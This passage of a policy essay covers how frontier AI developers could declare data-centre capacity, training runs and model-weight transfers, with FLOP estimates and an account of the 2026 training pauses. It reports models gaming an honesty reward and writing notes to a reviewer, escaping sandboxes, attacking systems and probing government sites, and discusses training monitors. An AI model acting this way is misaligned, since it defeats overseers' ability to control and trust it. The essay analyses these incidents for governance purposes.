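| Security level | An independent assessor or the home government | Very little | Which site is weakest |

The form needs separate entries for owner, operator and tenant because they are often different companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

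The address, owner and power capacity of a large data centre are mostly public already, so a developer loses little by confirming them. It would be safer to give chip counts, tenants' shares of the computing capacity and information about its use to a trusted third party than to publish them, and to give security details to the home government, as Belfield proposes.

Cost probably doesn't belong on the form. SpaceX stated in a draft of its IPO filing that the first two groups of chips at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, cost $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that this is roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark and that SpaceX removed the figure before publication. Competitors would like to know the figure, but it has no bearing on whether a model is safe.

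### How outsiders estimate capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers work out a data centre's capacity without entering it. They first find the site, usually from news reports, permits or earlier images. For example, after learning from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched images of one county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they looked like Amazon's in Indiana. They distinguish a data centre from a warehouse by its combination of large cooling units, rows of diesel generators and an electrical substation.

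Permits supply much of the remaining information. A US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site in a power cut, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Grid operators also announce large new connections. However, the equipment running at a site may not match its permit. The Decoder reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency found SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, was operating gas turbines in violation of federal law.

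The cooling equipment gives an independent estimate. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site can't run more computers than it can cool. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch's researchers worked out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. They then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

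IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing equipment. The overhead corrects for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as stated in a permit for the building, converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

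The method can produce large errors if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch's researchers once mistook the coolers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings, which can each house tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside. The researchers therefore compare sources where they can. For Abilene, they had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

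Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its database had 96 sites in November 2026, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. If the owners of all 96 declared their capacity honestly, about 19 declarations would still differ from Epoch AI's estimates by more than that factor. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the company about it, but only a much larger gap, or several in the same direction, would suggest that the company was lying.

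Outside estimators also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't easily find out why the two rankings differ. Declarations from the owners would help settle such disputes.

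Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data on more than 500 systems and covered an estimated 10 to 20% of existing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its newer database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Outsiders may know nothing about half of the total, although they know a good deal about the biggest sites.

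### From megawatts to training operations

Power is what outsiders can estimate best, but the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. To convert one into the other, take a data centre with 100 MW of IT power. Suppose that each accelerator, the specialised chip that does the AI work, needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the server and the network:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 accelerators

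Suppose also that each accelerator can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that a training run achieves 40% of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other:

71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would total about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twice the threshold in California's law.

These numbers fit Nvidia's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), on SpaceX's older Memphis site, gives 139 MW for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, or 1.4 kW each. A developer building today would use newer chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that gives about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 MW for the first group of chips at the newer site. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers and calculates 239 MW with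 the other computing equipment, or about 2.2 kW per chip. It puts each chip at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

With GB200s, 100 MW would support only about 46,000 accelerators, but they would perform about 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Part of the increase over H100s comes from counting less precise operations. The H100 figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, while the GB200 figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic.

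| Assumption for a 100 MW site over 90 days | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, but the 100 MW includes cooling and other building loads | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200s, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200s, 8-bit, 40% of peak | 7.2 × 10²⁶ |
| H100s as in the first row, but only a quarter of them train the model | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |

The calculation multiplies its factors together, so an error of 50% in any one makes the result wrong by 50%. The least certain factors therefore matter most. The power estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Confusing IT power with the total for the building can add another factor of 1.2 to 1.4, and the arithmetic format can change the result by a factor of two. The chip type matters about as much as the power. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI ranks its computing capacity lower, at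 the equivalent of 818,000 H100s against 1,112,000. A form should therefore include the chip model and the arithmetic format as well as the number of chips.

Outsiders know least about how long a training run lasted and what share of the site it used, so an estimate of the site's capacity is much more useful as an upper limit on the run's compute than as a measure of it. Even if every H100 in the example ran at peak speed for 90 days, the site couldn't exceed about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. For the largest sites, though, the upper limit is now so high that it rules out very little. At 40% of its peak speed, the whole of Colossus 2 would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 32 hours.

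### Training and serving look the same from outside

The same accelerators can train a new model or run a finished one to answer users' requests. In the H100 example, a developer that used a quarter of its chips for training would stay below 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, while one that used half would exceed it, even though both would have identical buildings, permits and declared capacity.

Published descriptions of a site can differ on whether its chips are for training models, serving users or both. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that the chips would serve users, while IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) said the deal covered both training and serving. Anthropic said only that the deal would improve capacity for subscribers to two of its Claude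 plans.

Knowing what Colossus 1 does would not show how much computing Anthropic uses for training. If it takes over requests that other data centres used to handle, Anthropic can use the freed chips there for training. A developer's declaration of use should cover all its computing, for instance by giving the share of chip-hours that went to training in the previous quarter. Reporting on the previous quarter also reveals less about the next release than reporting current use would.

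Detailed power readings might help show whether a data centre is training a model or serving users, because users make fewer requests at night while a training run normally continues. But a developer can fill the quiet hours with other work. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is also the same as in serving, because the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Chips that keep a verifiable record of what they ran could eventually settle the question.

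### Capacity that gets counted twice or not at all

Rented chips are the most likely source of honest mistakes. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 1, which have the computing power of about 276,000 H100s, and Anthropic uses them. These chips would be counted twice if both companies included them in their totals, and not at all if SpaceX declared only what it uses and Anthropic only what it owns.

The simplest fix is to have the chip owner declare everything it owns, and each tenant declare what it rents, under the same site number. A third party could then check that the tenants' shares add up to no more than the owner's total. This would be especially useful at Colossus 2, which has three users: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business. SpaceX said in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 there while also selling capacity to Anthropic. Either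 company can end that contract with 90 days' notice, so each entry needs a start date and an end date. Dates would also prevent confusion like that in an Epoch AI table of record-breaking sites, which lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 beside dates in 2024, long before Anthropic rented the site.

The form would also need frequent updates. Colossus 2's estimated computing capacity quadrupled between January and June 2026, so a yearly form filed in January could have understated it by a factor of four by June. A developer could file an update whenever a site's capacity changed by 25%, for example.

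Computing work is harder to see when it is split across sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes US sites with at least roughly 100 MW of planned IT power and uses a lower threshold elsewhere. Ten 50 MW sites in the United States could hold as many chips as one 500 MW site without appearing in the database. Training is harder across distant sites because the chips have to exchange a lot of data, but a developer can easily serve users from many small sites and free its large ones for training. Developers should therefore declare at least a combined total for their small sites, along with any fast links between them.

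Companies' forms would not reveal a data centre that a government had deliberately hidden, and a developer might not even know where a government customer runs its models. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power plant to disguise the electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for the use of known data centres from finding secret ones, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods.

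Outsiders can learn a lot about a foreign site that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of IT power. The researchers took blurred colours over spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars as signs that buildings had started operating. They couldn't count the chips from these signs. To estimate the number in one unfinished building, they multiplied its reported capacity of 100,000 chips by about 76%, the share of racks reportedly occupied in the surrounding district.

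Even a complete map of data centres may not show who is using the chips, because a Chinese company can rent them in a third country through a cloud provider. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "know your customer" rule (requiring providers to identify who is renting) or something similar. Voluntary declarations by the main cloud companies would fill part of this gap, but a small provider whose business depends on discretion has little reason to take part.

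### What developers already publish

Frontier developers already announce a lot of capacity without anyone requiring them to. In May 2026, Anthropic said Colossus 1 would give it more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, close to Epoch's estimate of 340 MW. It also listed several other deals:

- up to 5 GW with Amazon, including nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026
- 5 GW with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, starting in 2027
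- $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud
- a $50 billion investment with the data-centre company Fluidstack

OpenAI's Stargate programme had reached about 7 GW of planned capacity towards a target of 10 GW, according to Quartz (2026). Elon Musk has posted chip counts for the Colossus sites on social media. SpaceX's share filing gave the most precise figures, but it was less voluntary, since US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose important facts about the business.

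These announcements are hard to add together. Anthropic's list states some items in power and others in money, and it includes both running capacity and plans. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the Fluidstack investment would pay for about 1.3 GW if all of it went on building and equipping data centres. The Microsoft figure can't be converted this way because it is for renting computers over an unstated period.

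The companies also have reasons to make these numbers look large. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal together with higher usage limits for its customers, and investors like growth. States filling in arms-control forms were usually tempted to leave things out. A developer might have both incentives, and emphasise its planned gigawatts to investors while telling a regulator only about the chips in use. A common form that separates running capacity from planned capacity would make the two accounts easier to compare.

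## Declaring training runs before, during and after they happen

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing power, but they mostly have to rely on the developer to learn when it is training a model, how large the run is and what the company expects from it.

A training run usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), software rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks such as repairing a program. A task's files, tools and scoring rules make up its environment. The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 all involved RL, but the main legal thresholds were set when pretraining used almost all the computing power.

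### What to tell whom before a run

The table lists the eight things that Belfield thinks a company could share before training, with reasons for and against sharing each. The last column shows who would receive each one under Kolt and colleagues' scheme.

| Information | Reason to share it | Reason to withhold it | Recipients under the other scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Testers and governments can prepare | Rivals can estimate the release date | Governments only |
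| Expected FLOP | Shows which legal thresholds will apply | Reveals costs and likely performance | Governments only |
| Training data, such as biological sequences | Hints at dangerous skills | Reveals valuable sources and invites copyright lawsuits | Governments only |
| Expected capability and risk | Warns of thresholds ahead | Reveals likely performance | Unclear: risk assessments go to all participants, details of runs only to governments |
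| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Shows that the company is watching for surprises | May expose weak points | Governments, other developers and experts |
| Site, owner and power source of the computers | Helps rule out secret runs | Reveals costs and may attract attackers | Governments only |
| Security measures | Shows where the company needs help | Helps thieves | Governments, other developers and experts |
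| Who will test the model, and for how long | Lets others judge the testing | Very little | Governments, other developers and experts |

The only details Belfield firmly reserves for governments are those that would help attackers. Belfield says companies should weigh the commercial harm of publishing dates, FLOP, data, capability and location against the public benefit, but doesn't say which is greater, so two companies could follow the proposal faithfully and publish very different amounts. Kolt and colleagues are clearer about who should receive what, but they leave open whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a capability threshold.

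The two proposals also differ on sharing security information. Kolt and colleagues would send descriptions of security standards and staff screening to other developers, while Belfield would limit what rivals receive. Belfield's approach seems safer because a thief could steal the descriptions from any developer that receives them.

Kolt and colleagues ask for more detail about training methods, including the reward functions used to score a model's attempts in RL. These details may now be the most important ones for safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 real RL environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, though Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. A government that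 knew only the dates and FLOP of such a run could not have anticipated the model's behavior.

Belfield argues that disclosure would be a small burden because companies already hold all the information. That is true of dates and chips, which a company must settle before training starts, but less true of reinforcement learning (RL). Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged problems in over 10% of those in use. Before the freeze, Anthropic could hardly have given a government an accurate description of its training.

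### From the plan to the release

Those who will test the model gain most from hearing about a planned run. A government institute that hears of a model two weeks before release has to drop other work or test it superficially. If it learns in January that training will end in May, it has time to hire a biologist and build new tests. Belfield adds that police forces, schools and job centres could prepare too. Developers change their plans, though, so a declaration should give ranges and the date of the next update.

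A notice given when the run starts needs only a date and a site. It lets a government's cybersecurity agency protect the computers while they hold an unfinished model worth stealing. But a rival that knows the start date and the usual length of a run can estimate the release date, so this notice is better given to governments and testers than to the public. Belfield expects the site to become obvious anyway, because a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training. Companies now share very large sites and rent out capacity at them, which weakens that argument.

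During the run, a developer tests checkpoints and sometimes finds that training has gone wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

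Other developers can use a description like that to look for the same habits in their own models. The description doesn't have to reveal the environment, which may be a trade secret. A government would probably care more about whether the model is close to a risk threshold and whether anyone can stop the run quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one procedure for doing this. When automated monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI could report how often this happens without saying what the model was learning.

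When the run ends, the developer can compare the actual dates, FLOP and test results with its plan and explain any differences. It should also identify the version it considers finished, because testers need to know they examined the model customers will get.

A developer may then use the model internally for months, or never release it. OpenAI said that an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main driver of the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Disclosure that starts at release would never have covered that model. California's quarterly summaries of internal use cover such models, but a developer can pause and restart training several times between summaries.

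Most of the commercial reasons for secrecy are gone once a model is released, since rivals can try it themselves, but developers still say little about the training run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new flagship came from its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. If those were GB200s running at 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. A 30-day run would total 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a 120-day run 2 × 10²⁷. Without the run's dates, the number of chips gives only a rough idea of its size.

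### Choosing what triggers a declaration

Declaring training runs requires a threshold for which ones are large or dangerous enough to declare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments based it on computing power. A model's capabilities would be a more direct measure, but people often learn them only after training, when someone could already steal or misuse the model. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a run will use before it starts. A computing threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such runs.

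President Biden's 2023 order had a main threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences, which could be dangerous at a much smaller size. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The state laws that followed kept the 10²⁶ figure but dropped the advance notice.

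The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Belfield's figure, so it would have been above the European threshold and below the American one. Belfield expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only a few frontier systems. At the rate calculated earlier, though, Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three hours.

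Spending is another possible trigger. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. Accountants can check a cost, but the amount of computing a dollar buys changes quickly. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and a GB200 costs $4. With the speeds used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million on H100s and $55 million on GB200s. A developer could therefore fall below the spending threshold by training the same model on newer chips.

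Measured capability comes closest to what people worry about. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI committed to testing models for dangerous abilities during development and before release. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached this level and required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached it.

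The capability trigger worked in that case, but only once there was a model to test. Tests also become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, and OpenAI, concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A developer that sets the threshold, runs the tests and can change both has a lot of control over when it must declare anything. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

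Computing power is therefore the better trigger before a run, when there is nothing to test, and capability is the better one afterwards.

### Where one run ends and the next begins

Compute thresholds work badly for RL because a small amount of it can change a model a lot. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the model) for each token, and generating text takes two. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens:

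6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just over the EU's threshold and far below California's. The developer then gives the model a million RL tasks, with 64 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 1.28 × 10¹² tokens, and generating each one and then learning from it takes eight operations per parameter:

8 × 10¹¹ × 1.28 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The RL adds only about 8% to the total, even if it turns a model that can explain a security flaw into one that can break into a network. California's law counts RL, but the model stays far below 10²⁶. In Europe, the model had already crossed the threshold in pretraining, so the RL phase doesn't cross a new one. RL runs at frontier developers can be much bigger than this, but it is still hard to tell from their size what the model learns.

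Developers also keep training the same model. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large RL run after holding back such runs for "future versions of Astra", and it released Astra itself six days later. An observer could reasonably call this one long run, two runs or the start of a new model. It is also unclear whether the three days of training that Anthropic discarded in a rollback should count toward Mythos Preview's total.

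When Belfield wrote in 2024, each frontier developer could manage only one or two large training runs a year, and each run took months and a large share of the company's computers. In August 2026, OpenAI simultaneously had a very large RL run on hold, smaller training runs continuing, and a significant number of other Astra jobs paused.

Developers can avoid compute thresholds almost completely through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires much of the other's ability. Suppose a developer has a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The developer generates two trillion tokens with this model and trains a new 10-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the training takes 1.2 × 10²³, which together is less than a hundredth of the compute used to train the original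 model. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it may keep a particular dangerous skill. New York's 2025 version tried to close this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

A voluntary scheme could track each model instead of each training run. The developer would send an update whenever it began a new phase of reinforcement learning, found a dangerous new ability, gave the model more access inside the company or distilled it into another model. The developer would send more than one or two updates a year, but each could be short.

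### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, the most detailed public statements about particular training runs came from developers that had stopped some of those runs. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra may have been the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically over its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The table compares the dates of the main events with the dates the companies announced them.

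| Event | Date of event | Date of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, dates not given | 18 August |
| OpenAI restarts its large RL run | 28 August | 1 September |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | "Several weeks", dates not given | 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About 20 September | 25 September |
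| OpenAI resumes that training | 1 October | 23 October |

In its August statement, OpenAI told rivals that it had paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. The statement didn't give the size of that run, the share of OpenAI's computers the pause affected or the evidence that would justify a restart. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down a service used for training. Some of the training that depended on it later resumed, so that date doesn't show when the two-week pause began.

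OpenAI did disclose that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, though the share varies widely. Fortune (2026) quotes experts' estimates that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company that spends this much is probably taking the problem seriously, but the figures don't show how much frontier training it gave up.

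Anthropic revealed more about how its training works but just as little about the extent of its pause. It told rivals which kinds of environments encourage cheating, how it screens them and where its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings. It said most RL had resumed but some high-risk environments remained on hold. It did not name the models, count the environments or say how much training continued. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed computer systems in which models train.

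News reports made these pauses sound broader than they were. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic said it had paused only higher-risk environments on those models. OpenAI said in a September post that its pause "did not halt all research". A rival that read only the news reports would have overestimated how cautious both companies were.

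Press reports differ on the cause and start date of the September pause. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked it to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents on federal websites and dated the decision to Friday 25 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* attributed it to an agent that had reached an outside chatbot from a training environment meant to have no internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later said it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped one run first and the others five days later, but its statements, as reported in the press, don't make this clear.

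OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It then resumed, but didn't tell the public until 22 days later. During that time, a rival that relied on OpenAI's last statement would have believed that OpenAI was still paused. In the assurance game described earlier, that rival would overestimate the chance that others were being cautious, and might keep its own training paused even though OpenAI had restarted.

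It was reasonable to delay part of the October announcement because OpenAI's test agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers needed time to fix them before criminals could read about them. But OpenAI could have announced the restart in one sentence on 1 October without mentioning any flaw. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI also didn't explain what improvements would justify giving models in training broader internet access again.

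Outsiders had almost no way to check these statements. Satellite images can't show whether an RL run has stopped. Two outside researchers, one each from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, were inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could read internal code and documents on devices that never left the premises. But their job was to review the monitoring system, not to confirm the pause, and OpenAI had the right to redact their public summary.

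A reviewer with similar access could check a pause fairly easily. Large clusters run software that assigns chips to jobs and records when each job starts and stops. The reviewer could compare those records with the announcement and publish one line on whether they matched. The developer would first have to name the runs and the dates. California's ban on materially false statements doesn't help much, because "several weeks" is hard to prove false.

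### Whether to announce a run in advance

These announcements mostly came after the runs, so they avoid the hardest question, which is whether to declare runs in advance. Belfield argues that advance notice gives governments time to prepare, reassures them that nobody is training a dangerous model in secret and lets everyone compare the plan with the result. Belfield also acknowledges that rivals may change their plans to beat the announced dates.

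Suppose company A announces that it will start training in February and release the model in July. Company B was planning to release its own model in August, after ten weeks of testing. By cutting the tests to five weeks, B can release first and may win customers. Notices of military exercises don't create this incentive, because a neighbour gains nothing by holding its own exercise earlier.

The effect depends on what B believed before. Rivals already watch data centres and hear rumours, and a company that knows nothing definite may assume the worst. If B had feared that A would release in May, the July date gives B two more months to finish its tests. An announcement is most likely to make B hurry when it shows that A is closer to release than B thought.

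A could avoid much of this risk by announcing its precautions but not the date. If A says that outside testers will have ten weeks with the model and names the results that would delay release, B learns how careful A intends to be without getting a deadline to beat. A can give the dates and expected FLOP to its government and the testers, who need them, and publish them after release. It could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record, so that it can later prove it did not change the plan.

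Developers that oppose licensing may have another reason not to give notice of training runs voluntarily, even if the first notice would do them no harm. In 2024, Belfield described how compulsory notice could develop into a required risk assessment and eventually into approval by a regulator before training.

The 2026 announcements provide little evidence about how rivals react. OpenAI's statement of 18 August came closest to advance notice, because it revealed that the company's largest planned RL run was still to come. OpenAI restarted a large RL run ten days later. No competitor publicly changed its schedule in response, but a company that cut its tests short to get ahead would probably not announce it.

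Developers also need to announce pauses promptly if they want to influence rivals, who can't match a two-week pause that they hear about afterwards. If a developer announces a pause when it begins and states the conditions for ending it, competitors can decide whether to pause as well, although an agreement between them to do so could raise competition-law problems. They could also use the time to catch up. A prompt notice of the restart would at least let companies that had also paused know that the developer had resumed.

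## Keeping declarations accurate when models can be copied or transferred in minutes

A developer can declare who holds a model's weights and where, but the declaration could be wrong within the hour.

### How long a copy takes

Take a model with a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the file is 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A data-centre connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can send it in about 13 minutes:

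8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, the transfer takes about 22 hours. Real connections rarely sustain full speed, but storing the parameters at 4 bits each halves the file size, usually with only a small loss of quality.

European states give 42 days of notice before a large military exercise. In that time, the faster connection could transfer more than 4,500 copies of this model one after another, and the home connection could transfer 45.

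Missiles are much easier to track than model weights. An American Minuteman III is 18 metres long and weighs about 36 tonnes. Under START I, the US-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, inspectors from the other country stayed at certain sites around the clock. They inspected every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item limited by the treaty (Wasil, Barnett et al., *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). A terabyte of data fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so inspectors looking for model weights would have to search people too.

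Missiles also stay countable because each one can be in only one place. A country that had 400 missiles in January, then built 10 and destroyed 30, has 380. When it moves one between bases, the first base has one fewer. But copying a model file leaves the original in place, so the number of copies can rise without any factory production or missing original to reveal the increase.

Copies of a model also multiply in normal use. A one-terabyte model needs about 16 H100s to run, because each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic announced a figure of 220,000 chips for Colossus 1. If all of them were H100s serving one model of this size, the site would hold nearly 14,000 copies, and the total would change whenever software reassigned chips. An inventory of copies would be pointless, so a useful declaration has to cover who controls the weights and who can use the model.

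### How a model changes hands

| Kind of transfer | What it does to an earlier declaration | Does the developer know? | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying to another site or cloud | The list of places is incomplete, and a cloud company may now have physical control of a copy | Yes | Usually, by deleting the copy |
| Licensing the weights | There is a second holder | Yes | Only if the licensee cooperates |
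| Licensing access | The holder is still correct, but the list of users is not | Yes | Yes, by switching access off |
| Sale of the company | The owner is wrong, though no file has moved | Yes | No |
| Open release | Nobody can ever complete the list of holders again | Yes | No |
| Theft | There is a secret holder | Often not | No |
| Distillation | Every entry is still correct, but another company has much of the model's ability | Sometimes, from records of use | No |
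| Staff leaving with know-how | Every entry is still correct, but a rival may be able to build something similar | It knows who left but not what they will use | No |

Licensing weights is much riskier than licensing access. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted the files on a public file-sharing network. If Meta had filed a list of approved holders that month, the list would have stayed accurate for only a few days.

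Developers can withdraw access to their models, but users may still have other ways to reach them. Cursor, a coding tool, offered its customers OpenAI's models but held no copy of them. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that access would end on 12 November because the company couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* notes that Cursor's users could still have reached the models with their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

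OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access on 12 November without naming a new date, and SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that also covers Astra. An accurate entry for this one customer would have needed five updates in 110 days, including the change of owner and the August notice.

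SpaceX had become a frontier developer earlier that year when it took over xAI on 2 February, including the Grok models and the Colossus data centre, as AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts. Any declaration from January that named xAI as an independent owner was then out of date, although the weights may not have moved.

The sale of a company can at least be announced months before it closes. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the platform where developers publish open models, for $12.93 billion. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has been asking how it would affect competition. Developers have uploaded more than 3 million models to the platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face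 for $12.93 billion*. The sale will give Nvidia control of the platform's download records and of decisions about which models to remove, but not exclusive control of the models, since anyone can already download most of them.

Open release is the only kind of transfer after which a developer can never list everyone who holds the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, in January 2025. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy takes about nine minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall such a model and that users can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

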